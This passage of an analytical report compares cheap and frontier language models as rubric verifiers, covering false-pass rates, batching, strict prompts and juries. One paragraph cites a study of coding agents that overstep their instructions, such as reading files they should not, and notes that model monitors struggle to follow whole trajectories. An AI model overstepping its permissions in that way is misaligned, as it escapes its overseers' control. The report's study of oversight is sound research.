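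A similar limit applies to false passes. Each of DeepSeek's false passes is either one that Opus also made or a criterion that Opus failed and DeepSeek passed. At a base rate of 10%, there are about 25 criteria of the second kind, so DeepSeek makes at most about 25 more false passes than Opus. The number that Opus makes is unknown.

Gemini 3.1 Pro passed about 9% of the criteria that lawyers had failed in the labels Drozdov and colleagues collected, compared with 10% for Sonnet 4.6 and 17% for GPT-5.4. If Opus missed a similar share of 235 failures on LAB, it would wrongly pass between 20 and 40 by itself, which is about as many as DeepSeek could add, or more. This is only a rough illustration, because the tasks differ and the lawyers failed just 110 criteria in total.

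In the same data, the false-pass rate depends heavily on whose verdicts are the reference. Sonnet 4.6 was stricter than the lawyers, failing 39.3% of the criteria compared with their 32.3%. Measured against Sonnet's verdicts, the lawyers' majority would have a false-pass rate of 26%, more than twice DeepSeek's 10.7% against Opus. Some of DeepSeek's false passes may likewise be cases in which Opus was too strict.

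Model judges can also be far too generous. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, describes a Polish study of the exam for a public-procurement appeals board. A model judge scored three AI-written judgments between 85 and 90 out of 100, even though it had the official criteria and the correct legal analysis. The exam committee had failed all three for fundamental errors, with scores of 8 to 37. Three judgments are too few to estimate an error rate, but a second model that made the same mistakes would have looked accurate if measured by its agreement with the first.

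Faulty material can also lead judges to make the same errors. LAB's grading program, for example, once dropped tracked changes. Two judges that receive the same incomplete text may well give the same wrong verdict, and their agreement will not reveal the problem. Vals AI also reports that Harvey has since removed 17 unsolvable criteria from LAB's private test tasks. The June study used public tasks, which may contain a few similar criteria.

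Making models agree more with each other does not necessarily make them agree more with people. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) found the parts of each rubric on which five judges from three companies disagreed most, and had one of the judges, Claude Opus 5.5, rewrite them. On a set of news summaries, the judges then agreed with each other more, but their agreement with human experts did not detectably change. On two other datasets, neither kind of agreement clearly improved. The checklist prompt has the same weakness, since the loop tuned DeepSeek towards Opus's verdicts and nobody checked whether lawyers would prefer DeepSeek's new verdicts.

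Trivedy and colleagues note that Opus, GPT-5.5 and Sonnet disagree on 4% to 5% of labels, and they question the common assumption that closed frontier models are the gold standard. Harvey used judges from several model families for its benchmark results, but the verifier study relied on Opus alone.

### Would lawyers be a better reference?

Lawyers disagree as well. In the study by Drozdov and colleagues, two lawyers gave the same verdict 83.4% of the time on average, while the three models matched the lawyers' majority on 86.5% to 87.4% of the criteria. Nagl points out that this compares each model with a majority but each lawyer with another individual. A majority verdict is more stable than one lawyer's, so the higher figures don't show that the models judged better than the lawyers. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) used a matched human baseline and found that frontier judges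 did significantly worse than that baseline in nearly all comparisons, even on items where the human raters were unanimous.

Expert labels also depend on the rubric. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 51 lawyers to assess legal work that a model had written at three intended levels of quality. When the lawyers compared two pieces directly, their choices put the levels in nearly the intended order, with an average rank correlation of 0.91. When they scored the work with rubrics from an older Harvey benchmark, the correlation was 0.15. One possible reason is that those rubrics did not cover the qualities that separated the levels, since about three quarters of the comparisons on single criteria were ties.

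This is a problem with using rubrics to rank work, and it does not mean that the lawyers misread individual criteria. The majority verdict of several lawyers is still the best available reference for testing whether a verifier can tell if a memo meets a given requirement. Nobody has yet published such verdicts for the outputs in the June study.

### Forty tasks by one agent

The study reports no confidence intervals, although sampling error could be substantial. If Opus marked 235 criteria as failed, a simple 95% interval for DeepSeek's false-pass rate with separate calls is about 7% to 15%. The true uncertainty is probably larger because the criteria come from only 40 outputs. Several criteria may concern the same paragraph of a memo, so misreading that paragraph can cause several errors at once.

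Despite this, the gap between Haiku and DeepSeek is much too wide to be due to sampling error. At the same base rate, Haiku would have missed about 114 failures with separate calls and DeepSeek about 25. The difference between DeepSeek's two modes is about 12 criteria, so the direction is plausible but the size is uncertain. The difference between its old and new prompts is three criteria, which is too small to interpret.

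All the outputs came from one agent, and a verifier's false-pass rate may depend on how the agent fails. If a weak agent omits an issue, most verifiers should notice. A stronger agent may more often discuss the issue but get one detail wrong, and DeepSeek tended to pass such answers. Vals AI's current leaders fail only about 4% of LAB's criteria. DeepSeek's false-pass rate on their work could be higher than 10.7%, yet its overall agreement might still look excellent because there would be few failures to miss.

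The tasks cover four of LAB's 24 practice areas and include no litigation. Both companies also benefit commercially if readers conclude that cheap verification works. LangChain sells a product for monitoring and evaluating agents, which it advertises at the end of the article, and Harvey wanted cheap verdicts for training its own models. They did publish unfavourable findings, such as Haiku's high false-pass rates and the loss of agreement from batching, but an independent test would still be valuable.

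### Since June

No one seems to have independently replicated the result. The closest thing to a follow-up is Harvey's choice of Kimi 2.6 as the judge for training Tenet. The choice shows that Harvey found an open-weight judge good enough for training, but Harvey did not publish error rates or name the other candidates, so we can't tell from it how Kimi 2.6 compares with DeepSeek.

Published LAB scores still rely on separate calls and more expensive judges. According to *Harvey LAB*, a leaderboard run by Mercor, which supplies expert data for AI training, the judge checks one criterion at a time. Vals AI uses GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6. Harvey notes that it changed the judges' instructions to make caching more efficient, which lowers costs without requiring a judge to track a whole rubric.

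Anyone could test the June findings more thoroughly, because LAB's public tasks, rubrics and software are free to use. With separate calls, DeepSeek and Opus disagreed on only about 94 criteria, few enough for a small panel of lawyers to decide which model was right on each. The panel would also need to check a sample of the roughly 2,250 criteria on which the models agreed, to look for shared errors. This would take more work, but without it nobody can say how many failures both models missed.

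## How much accuracy is lost with open-weight and smaller models?

The legal study measured how often cheap verifiers agree with an expensive one. Measuring how often each is right requires labels from people, which Peng and colleagues collected for 2,458 criteria in RuVerBench, a benchmark they released in June 2026. Most of the cheap models they tested are only a few points less accurate than frontier models on finished reports, but some are more than ten points less accurate on long records of an agent's work.

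### Reports and trajectories

RuVerBench has 1,615 criteria for research reports, which average 7,100 tokens, and 843 for coding agents' trajectories, the full records of their steps, tool calls and results. The trajectories average 49,400 tokens and run to as many as 180 turns. A hired team and an internal group annotated the criteria and agreed on 90.4% of them. Their work took about 500 hours, which Peng and colleagues value at $24,500 at American rates. That is about $10 per criterion, roughly a hundred times what Harvey's frontier judge seems to have cost.

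Eighteen models then judged the same material, one criterion per call. The table gives balanced accuracy for seven of them, averaged over four categories of criterion in each domain. Random guessing would score 50.

| Verifier | Weights | Reports | Trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators, average | | 94.5 | 90.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | closed | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | closed | 91.4 | 89.4 |
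| Claude Opus 4.7 | closed | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | open | 92.2 | 84.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | open | 90.2 | 81.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | open | 85.6 | 72.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | open | 88.1 | 71.6 |

Subtracting a score from 100 gives the average of the false-pass and false-fail rates. For Opus 4.7, that average is about 8% on reports and 15% on trajectories. For Qwen3.5-9B, which is small enough to run on a single graphics card, it is 12% on reports and 28% on trajectories.

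The reference judge in the legal study was Opus 4.7. On reports, Kimi K2.6 did slightly better than Opus 4.7, and DeepSeek V4 Flash did 1.5 points worse. This supports the legal study's main finding, using human labels and a different kind of document.

The human scores are slightly inflated. When both groups gave the same label, it became the final one, so a mistake they shared counts as correct. On trajectories, the hired team scored 94.8 and the internal group 86.2, and GPT-5.4's score fell between the two.

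Trajectories are harder to verify because the evidence is scattered. To check a rule about tool use, a verifier may have to find every relevant call, read the results, and see whether the agent later fixed a failed attempt. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 86.7 on whether the agent did the requested task, level with Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, but 74.4 on tool use, where GPT-5.4 scored 89.7. GPT-OSS-20B scored 80.0 on the requested task and 59.2 on tool use. A higher price did not always bring a higher score, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored only 72.1 on tool use.

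*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (October 2026), a study of coding agents that overstep their instructions, found a similar pattern. Three models judged 200 cases that people had also labelled. The models agreed well with people on narrow checks, such as whether the agent had read files it shouldn't, but struggled when they had to follow all the agent's actions from start to finish. Gemini 3 Flash, one of Google's cheaper models, was the most reliable, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2.

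Small differences in RuVerBench scores are unreliable because the benchmark has few failed criteria. There are only 145 in coding and perhaps 16 in tool use, which has about 92 criteria. The 13-point gap between Opus 4.7 and Qwen3.5-9B is too large to be noise, but the 0.7-point gap between Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6 could easily be noise.

Peng and colleagues switched on reasoning for all but one of the eighteen models, often at the highest setting, so a team that turns reasoning down to save money may get worse results than these. They do not report what the verdicts cost.

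Cheap verifiers save the most money on trajectories, where they also lose the most accuracy. Without caching, reading 49,400 tokens for each criterion costs about $247 per 1,000 criteria on Opus 4.7 and about $7 on V4 Flash at its original price, excluding output tokens.

A verifier's ranking also depends on which model's work it checks. Four models produced the trajectories in RuVerBench. When Peng and colleagues ranked the judges separately on each model's trajectories, the correlations between the rankings ranged from 0.78 to 0.89, which is high, but some judges changed places. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) makes the general point that error rates measured on one agent do not necessarily carry over to another, although its method has not yet been tested with live judges.

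### Two ways to misread a criterion

Peng and colleagues read through the frontier models' mistakes and found two main types. In "partial satisfaction", the verifier gives a false pass to work that meets only part of the criterion. In "requirement expansion", it gives a false fail to work for not meeting a requirement that isn't in the criterion.

One criterion required a table row about a particular study to include the study's title, a statistical test and a measure of industry diversification. Qwen3.5-27B wrongly passed a row that contained the market, the period and the main conclusion. Gemini 3.1 Pro made a similar mistake when it passed a report that had to use only information from 2019 to 2023. The report stated that period as its scope but relied on some older evidence.

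Opus 4.7 made the opposite error in one case. An answer correctly described a GitHub filter that catches code copied from public sources. Opus marked the criterion unmet because the answer did not explicitly call the filter a necessary safeguard, but the annotators judged it met.

Whether a model tends to be too strict or too lenient depends on the material. On trajectories, GPT-5.4 was strict and often treated optional steps as compulsory, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.7 sometimes overlooked missing steps. On reports, GPT-5.4 and Gemini were lenient, while Opus was strict, especially about facts and formatting. Legal memos are more like reports than trajectories, so Opus may well have been too strict in some of the cases that the legal study counted as DeepSeek's "false passes".

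### Why strict prompts help some models and hurt others

Peng and colleagues tried to remedy partial satisfaction by telling the verifier to be strict. On a fifth of the benchmark, they instructed six models to pass a criterion only if the output met it explicitly and completely, and to fail anything implicit, ambiguous or partial. The table shows how many points each model's score changed, with the models in order of their original scores on trajectories.

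| Verifier | Reports | Trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | −4.0 | −9.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −2.5 | −1.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | −2.9 | −4.6 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | +1.0 | +2.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −2.6 | +8.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +0.4 | +11.8 |

Balanced accuracy weights the two error rates equally, so a strict prompt raises it only if the false-pass rate falls by more points than the false-fail rate rises. The sum of the two rates fell by about 24 points for Qwen3.5-27B on trajectories but rose by about 18 for Kimi K2.6.

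The weaker models were probably passing too much work, so the instruction to be strict corrected more verdicts than it spoiled. Kimi was already closer to the right balance, and the same instruction led it to expand the requirements. Peng and colleagues offer a more general explanation, that small models are more sensitive to wording.

The standard prompts may also explain why strictness helped the weaker models so much less on reports than on trajectories. The standard report prompt already included an instruction to fail an answer that "only partially addresses" a criterion. The standard trajectory prompt had no such line, so the strict version added a new instruction there.

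The numbers are rough because a fifth of the coding criteria contains only about 29 fails, and one changed verdict on a fail can move the score by around two points. The large changes for Kimi, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen are probably real, but the other changes may not be.

A "flexible" prompt, which told the verifier to accept equivalent wording, raised the scores of Kimi and GLM-5.1 on reports by about two points. On trajectories, it lowered the score of every model except Seed 2.0 Pro, and DeepSeek V4 Flash lost 8.1 points.

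These results are a reason to be wary of the checklist prompt in the legal study, which also told DeepSeek to be cautious. In RuVerBench, a stricter prompt made the same model slightly less accurate overall on reports. A team that tries a stricter prompt needs to measure both error rates, and measure them again whenever it changes the model.

### Five small models against five large ones

A single small model makes more mistakes than a large one, but several small models voting together might make fewer. *AsymmetryZero* (Looram, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2026) compared a jury of five large models with a jury of five small ones. Both juries judged the same answers, which four AI agents gave to 75 problems, mostly in science and mathematics. A criterion passed if at least three of the five judges passed it.

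The two juries agreed on 84% of the criteria on average, and on 76% to 90% depending on which agent had written the answers. The small models also disagreed more among themselves. They split three to two on 31% of the criteria, compared with 9% for the large models. One changed vote would reverse the verdict in such a split.

The small and large juries agreed most where the agents did worst, since it is easy to agree about answers that are mostly wrong. Agreement was 90% for GPT-5.4, which earned only about 15% of the available points, and 76% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which earned 50% from the large jury and 37% from the small one. The small jury was harsher on Gemini's answers, so small models are not always too lenient.

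Small models can give credit when a criterion is only partially satisfied. In one problem, a criterion required a proof that a specific function satisfied a certain equation, but the agent had only restated the general definition. All five large models marked the criterion as unmet, but two of the small ones, Gemma 3 4B and OLMo 3 7B, gave credit because the definition contained the right formula.

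The small jury costs 3% as much as the large one according to the paper's results table, and 4.2% to 5.6% as much according to its abstract. The 3% figure is the better one to use because it matches the costs listed in the table, $0.0019 per criterion for the small jury and $0.064 for the large one. The abstract's speed figures also differ from the table's, so the abstract may contain numbers from an earlier version.

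Most of this saving came from cheaper tokens. Each of the small jury's tokens cost about 13 times less, and it used about 2.5 times fewer of them per criterion. The large jury's $64 per 1,000 criteria is a lot for judging answers that were typically a page or less. Its five models together wrote 23,000 tokens per criterion, presumably nearly all for reasoning.

Looram and colleagues call the large models a "frontier" jury, but all five have open weights: DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5, GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 3.3 70B and Kimi K2.5. The study therefore compares large open models with small ones and omits the best closed models. It also has no human labels, so the 84% measures how interchangeable the juries are rather than the small jury's accuracy.

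### Where a small judge kept up

Two other studies tested smaller judges as part of work on writing rubrics. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) compared four models' verdicts with expert labels on more than 3,400 criteria for professional tasks. It measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-5 mini scored 0.581, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.580, GPT-5.2 0.560 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 0.556. GPT-5 mini, the smallest model, agreed with the experts as well as the others did, even though it ran with little reasoning. It gave the same verdict on 97.2% of criteria across eight runs.

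None of these scores is high, perhaps partly because the criteria are difficult. On a subset of 367, people without the relevant expertise agreed with the experts much less (0.281) than GPT-5 mini did (0.455), so asking a non-specialist to check a verifier's work would be a poor safeguard in a field like this.

Judges that agree with experts at similar rates can still differ widely in strictness. In a separate test, Tkachenko and colleagues had three models grade the same medical answers against rubrics written by physicians. One trained model's answers averaged 0.74 with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite as the judge, 0.68 with GPT-5 mini and 0.57 with Claude Sonnet 5. All three judges rated this model above a rival, but a team that required a score of 0.7 would have accepted it only with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite as the judge.

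*Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a judge chooses among software fixes. An agent produced 16 fixes for each bug, and the judge graded each fix against a rubric. The top-scoring fix passed the project's hidden tests for 52.6% of bugs with GPT-5-mini as the judge, and for 54.2% to 55.0% with GPT-5, depending on how long GPT-5 reasoned. The margin of error is about 2.2 points, so the models may be equally good. Choosing a fix at random would have succeeded 39.6% of the time.

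This result is encouraging for cheap judges, but it doesn't measure false passes. A judge that is slightly too generous to every fix can still rank the best fix first. The judges also saw only the final code change and not the agent's trajectory, the material on which small models did worst in RuVerBench.

The quality of the rubric matters too. Raghavendra and colleagues used GPT-5 to grade 100 criteria written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 100 by the smaller Qwen3-32B, five times each. GPT-5's grade was not the same all five times for 2% of Sonnet's criteria and 9% of Qwen's. Writing a rubric with Sonnet cost about 25 cents per bug, whereas grading a fix cost 0.3 cents. *Agentic Rubrics* (2026), their summary for their company, Scale, recommends paying for a frontier model to write the rubric once and using a lighter model to grade. That seems sensible for short outputs and precise criteria.

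### Does price predict the false-pass rate?

The clearest test with human-reviewed labels comes from the accounting firm PwC. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) altered about 60% of the claims in a long report on 25 topics, for example by changing a date or reversing cause and effect. Eight models then judged 624 pairs of a claim and its cited source, deciding whether the source was relevant and whether it supported the claim, which gave 1,248 decisions.

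The study's main measure is F1, which combines the share of a judge's passes that are correct with the share of deserved passes it gives. On factual support, the eight F1 scores lie between 0.65 and 0.75 and their confidence intervals all overlap, but the judges make very different errors. The next table gives error rates calculated from the published F1 and kappa scores and the number of claims that deserved to pass (115). Prices are relative to the cheapest model.

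| Judge | Price | F1 | False-pass rate | False-fail rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1 | 0.65 | 2% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 1.8 | 0.72 | 10% | 19% |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.1 | 0.71 | 5% | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.5 | 0.67 | 14% | 18% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9 | 0.71 | 10% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 0.67 | 2% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30 | 0.73 | 3% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49 | 0.75 | 3% | 32% |

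GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5.4-mini have almost the same F1, but GPT-5.4-mini passes about six times as many unsupported claims, while GPT-OSS-120B rejects nearly half of the supported ones. The three most expensive models and the cheapest one all have low false-pass rates.

All eight judges were too strict about whether the source was relevant. They passed between 42.9% and 72.0% of the pairs, while the final labels passed 79.3%. This may be partly because the instructions also covered whether the source backed up the claim, which was supposed to be a separate question.

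The study has some weaknesses. It used a single report with planted errors, which may be easier to catch than an agent's own mistakes. Two of the judges, GPT-5-mini and Opus 4.6, were also among the six models that proposed the labels before a person reviewed them.

In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested five newer models in September and October. Three are language models from the cheaper ranges of OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. The other two, Jev and Perplexity's open-weight Decider, are "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. The table shows each model's error rate on students' chemistry answers, measured against teaching assistants' labels, and on a chatbot's health advice, measured against the majority label from human raters. The cost is an average over all nine of the study's test sets.

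| Verifier | Cost per 1,000 criteria | Chemistry: false-pass | Chemistry: false-fail | Health: false-pass | Health: false-fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decider | $0.01 | 29% | 14% | 39% | 12% |
| Jev | $0.01 | 32% | 10% | 31% | 16% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.37 | 30% | 17% | 17% | 40% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $0.84 | 30% | 14% | 24% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $4.11 | 21% | 26% | 22% | 19% |

Gemini made the fewest false passes in chemistry, but Luna made fewer than Gemini on health advice, at a tenth of the price. The decision models cost almost nothing and were about as lenient as Luna and DeepSeek in chemistry, but clearly more lenient on health advice. Using a more expensive model from each of the three companies did not change the study's overall conclusions.

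In both domains, the verifier with the lowest false-pass rate had the highest false-fail rate. Similarly, in the PwC results, the five judges with false-pass rates of 5% or less wrongly failed at least 32% of the good claims, compared with about 20% for the other three. Much of the variation in false passes therefore seems to come from how strict a model is, which has little to do with its price.

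Instructions can matter more than the choice of model. When Rao and Callison-Burch gave Jev a short definition of what it means to meet a criterion, its false-pass rate in chemistry fell from 61% to 35%, while its false-fail rate stayed at about 10%. The same definition made almost no difference on health advice.

These texts are much shorter than an agent's trajectory, and there is still little evidence on how well the newest models judge long agent work. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (October 2026), a study of agents that operate a computer, reports that GPT-5.6 Terra, a mid-range OpenAI model, agreed with people on 90.5% of 4,390 criteria. But a model can agree with people on most criteria and still have a high false-pass rate, as the legal study showed.

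Price therefore predicts the false-pass rate poorly. It predicts overall accuracy on trajectories somewhat better, because the smallest models did badly there, but even there Kimi K2.6 roughly matched Opus 4.7. At the same price per token, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrongly passed about 10% of the unsupported claims in the PwC study and 48% of the criteria that Opus had failed in the legal study.

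## What changes when many criteria share one call?

Batching, or putting several criteria in one call, is the other way to reduce the cost of verification. It usually lowers accuracy by a few points when the verifier reads finished documents. It may lower accuracy far more when the verifier reads long records of an agent's work, although the evidence for that is limited.

### How a shared call can go wrong

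When Peng and colleagues batched the criteria for coding trajectories, they asked the model for one entry per criterion, with its identifier, a short reason and the verdict. They also told the model to include every identifier exactly once and not to rely on the order of the list.

Those instructions guard against skipped and mismatched items. If a model skips the seventh criterion and the grading program matches verdicts by position, every later verdict is assigned to the wrong criterion. Identifiers prevent this, but a badly formatted reply can still make a whole batch of verdicts unusable, whereas in a separate call it affects only one. When Peng and colleagues could not parse a reply, they assigned its verdicts at random and counted them with the rest.

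Divided attention is harder to detect. A verifier that checks twenty criteria in one call has to find the evidence for each one and keep it separate from the rest. It may also reason less about each criterion, and there was a hint of this in Harvey's prices.

One verdict can also influence the next. In people, psychologists call this the halo effect, where a rater who is impressed by one quality tends to give higher marks for the others. A language model generates each verdict with its earlier ones in context, so a long run of passes could make another pass more likely. For this reason, *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a free software package for grading with rubrics, makes one call per criterion by default. Its prompt also tells the judge not to let the overall quality of the work affect the verdict. But Rao and Callison-Burch rely on earlier research for the claim that separate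 calls help, and they don't compare separate calls with batching in their own experiments, which judge each criterion separately.

Researchers have mostly measured the combined effect of these problems. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared checking a whole checklist in one call with checking each criterion in a separate call, using chatbot answers. Separate calls were more accurate, and so were judges that reasoned before answering. Pan and colleagues suspect that criteria in the same call interfere with each other.

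However, the way they built their benchmark favours separate calls. Four models first judged each full checklist in one call, and the researchers kept only the criteria on which the models disagreed. The models then judged each of these criteria in a separate call. If they now agreed, their verdict became the reference label, and if not, two further models decided the label. Most of the labels (2,034 of 3,486) come directly from the separate calls. Batching would probably look better on an ordinary mix of criteria.

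### Two to five criteria per call

RuVerBench is a fairer test because it has human labels. Peng and colleagues ran six models on a fifth of the benchmark with different numbers of criteria per call. The table shows the change in balanced accuracy, in points, for five of the models compared with one criterion per call.

| Verifier | Reports, 2 per call | 3 | 4 | Trajectories, 2 per call | 3 | 4 | 5 |
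|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | −1.7 | −2.6 | −1.1 | −20.0 | −25.6 | −31.3 | −19.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −2.6 | −6.5 | −1.9 | −8.9 | −27.8 | −26.0 | −31.6 |
| GLM-5.1 | +0.3 | −5.4 | −1.1 | −4.9 | −19.3 | −23.0 | −35.4 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | −0.2 | −4.9 | −0.8 | −1.9 | −11.5 | −15.7 | −25.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −3.7 | −3.6 | −1.5 | −9.5 | +6.6 | −15.4 | −21.7 |

On research reports, most changes are small. The sixth model, Qwen3.5-27B, gained between 0.8 and 2.3 points. With four criteria per call, no model lost more than two points.

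On coding trajectories, all six models lost accuracy once a call contained four or five criteria, and the five in the table lost between 15 and 35 points. With two criteria per call, Kimi lost 20 points and Seed lost about two points. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 81.3 on the full set of trajectories when each criterion had its own call, so a loss of 31.6 points would leave it at about 50, the score for random guessing.

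### How firm is the coding result?

A fifth of the coding criteria is about 169, and only about 29 of those are fails. If the fails are spread evenly, the planning category has about three. The overall score is an average over four categories, and changing the verdict on one of those three fails moves it by about four points.

Even so, a few changed verdicts could not cause a 30-point loss across all 169 criteria. For DeepSeek's balanced accuracy to fall by 31.6 points, the sum of its false-pass and false-fail rates must rise by about 63 points. If new false passes caused the whole loss, DeepSeek would have to pass about 18 of the 29 fails it had previously caught.

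But each column may cover far fewer than 169 criteria. Peng and colleagues group the results by the actual number of criteria in a call, and the full benchmark has only about four coding criteria per task, so many tasks cannot fill a call of five. If the last column includes only tasks that can, some categories may contain only one fail, and the verdict on it would move the overall score by 12.5 points.

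Other oddities in the numbers also suggest small samples. On reports, five of the six models did worse with three criteria per call than with four, which makes little sense if only the batch size changed. On trajectories, GPT-OSS-120B gained 6.6 points with three criteria per call after losing 9.5 with two. GLM-5.1's loss with five per call would put its score at about 45, which is worse than guessing. The models also all judged the same material, so a few awkward criteria could lower all their scores at once.

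The uncertainty comes from which criteria were sampled, and repeating the calls doesn't reduce it. When Peng and colleagues repeated the separate calls on trajectories, the overall score varied little between runs, with a standard deviation of at most 1.1 points.

The losses are consistent enough that batching criteria on trajectories looks risky, but a team shouldn't expect its own loss to be 15 or 35 points. A larger sample, with false-pass and false-fail rates reported separately, would resolve much of the uncertainty.

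### Why did the legal study find such a small loss?

In the legal study, DeepSeek V4 Flash judged about 59 criteria per call and lost only two points of agreement. The studies measured accuracy differently, which could explain part of the contrast with trajectories. Suppose a verifier reading trajectories wrongly passes 25% of the failing criteria and wrongly fails 13% of the passing ones, for a balanced accuracy of 81%. If batching led it to pass everything, its balanced accuracy would drop to 50%, but its agreement would only drop from 85% to 83%, because 83% of the coding criteria pass.

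That did not happen in the legal study, where DeepSeek's false-pass rate rose only from 10.7% to 15.6%. Given the false-fail rates worked out earlier, its balanced accuracy fell by about three points whether Opus failed 5% or 30% of the criteria. The choice of measure therefore explains little of the difference.

The reference labels also differed. Scoring DeepSeek against Opus's labels would miss any mistakes that batching caused it to share with Opus. RuVerBench used human labels, but its losses on reports were about as small as those on legal memos, so using human labels instead of a model's does not by itself make the losses from batching look severe.

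The most likely explanation is the kind of material being judged. A memo or research report usually states a given fact in one or two places, but the evidence in a trajectory is scattered, so checking five rules against the whole trajectory at once is much harder than finding five facts in a memo.

Trajectories in RuVerBench are also about seven times as long as the reports, and no one has separated the effect of length from that of structure. Testing batched criteria on very long reports and very short trajectories could separate the two.

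Batching seems to matter less on short texts. In their comparison of language models with decision models, Rao and Callison-Burch ran three language models with and without batching on nine sets of essays, chat replies and exam answers. Batching made little difference to how often the decision models could replace the language models or to how similar their errors were.

### One overall score or many verdicts?

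Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, go further and recommend a single call as the default. They compared five ways of grading open-ended work:

- **Single rubric:** one call with the whole scoring guide.
- **List of items:** a separate pass/fail call for each item, with the results added up.
- **Criteria decomposition:** a model splits a general scoring guide into weighted parts.
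- **Metaprompting:** a model rewrites the scoring guide in more detail.
- **Prompt optimisation:** a program called DSPy adjusts the instructions to reduce errors on artificial examples.

The list-of-items method was tested on two datasets. One has 48 answers to biology questions, each with 1 to 22 items to check. The other has 70 logs of AI agents trying to order DNA online, and experts scored each log from 0 to 6. The table gives the average error in the total score, as a percentage of the scale.

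| Verifier | Biology: single rubric | Biology: list of items | DNA orders: single rubric | DNA orders: list of items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 12.0 | 14.4 | 3.8 | 8.6 |
| GPT-4o | 13.1 | 14.6 | 4.5 | 7.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 15.2 | 13.6 | 4.1 | 8.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 17.5 | 14.8 | 10.5 | 13.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 26.3 | 15.5 | 6.0 | 8.1 |

On biology, separate calls helped the three smaller models and slightly hurt the two larger ones. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models struggle to handle several criteria in one prompt. With only 48 answers, most of these differences could be due to chance, but Claude 3.5 Haiku's error fell by about 11 points with separate calls.

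On the DNA orders, a single call did better for all five models. This doesn't necessarily contradict the RuVerBench result, even though these logs also record an agent's actions and can run to tens of thousands of tokens, because the two studies measure different things. Dev and colleagues' single-rubric method returns one total score, not a verdict on each criterion. They measure the error in that total, where mistakes can cancel out. For example, a judge that wrongly passes one item and wrongly fails another still gets the total right.

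The DNA dataset also covers only six tasks, and the models are older and do not reason at length before answering. The result is useful for anyone who needs only an overall score, but a law firm can't learn from it whether a batched verifier will notice that a memo omits the Pinnacle restriction.

Splitting a general guide into parts did not help either. On a test of whether chatbots comply with harmful requests, splitting the guide raised GPT-4.1's error from 9.8% to 23.5%. On school essays, it made almost no difference to GPT-4.1's error but raised GPT-4o's from 11.9% to 15.5%. These results are a reason not to let a model invent criteria for a judgment that people make as a whole. They apply less to rubrics like LAB's, whose criteria are specific from the start.

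RAND's headline result, a 9 to 25 point reduction in error with the single-rubric method, comes from using a better model. The baselines were weaker models that also used single-rubric prompts. The table compares the methods. For small models or long lists, Dev and colleagues suggest trying separate calls and checking whether they help.

### Choosing evidence for each criterion

Batching gives a verifier all the evidence and all the criteria at once. Microsoft's Universal Verifier, described in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), takes almost the opposite approach for agents that use a web browser. It first finds the evidence for each criterion and then judges based on that evidence.

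One of their tasks is to find the best men's face wash according to *GQ* or *Men's Health* and buy it on Amazon. The agent leaves behind a list of actions and a series of screenshots. The verifier checks them as follows:

1. A model writes the rubric from the task alone, without seeing what the agent did.
2. A separate call for each screenshot rates its relevance to every criterion from 0 to 10. A smaller model can do this step.
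3. A program selects the most relevant screenshots for each criterion, up to five in the example below.
4. A model examines each selected screenshot and writes down what it proves.
5. A model scores the whole rubric using this evidence, which overrides the agent's own claims. Further calls look for unwanted side effects, such as an extra purchase, and decide whether the task succeeded.

Rosset and colleagues give a total of 65 calls for a typical attempt with 47 screenshots and three criteria, although the steps they list add up to 64. Of the listed calls, 47 are for rating the screenshots and ten are for examining the selected ones.

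That is more than twenty calls per criterion, but most of them are short. Judging each of the three criteria separately with all the screenshots would take only three calls, but the model would process 141 images. The Universal Verifier processes 57 in its rating and examination steps, plus any that the later steps include again. The difference in image count would grow with a longer rubric, because one call can rate a screenshot against every criterion.

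The system still batches criteria when it rates screenshots and when it scores the rubric, but it avoids asking a model to both search the entire record and judge every criterion in the same call.

Rosset and colleagues compared it with two earlier verifiers, WebVoyager and WebJudge, which do not use rubrics. They used 140 attempts labelled by their own experts and 106 labelled by annotators from Browserbase, an outside company. In the next table, a false pass is a failed task that the verifier accepted, not an error on a single criterion.

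| Verifier | Model | Own labels: false-pass | Own labels: false-fail | Outside labels: false-pass | Outside labels: false-fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
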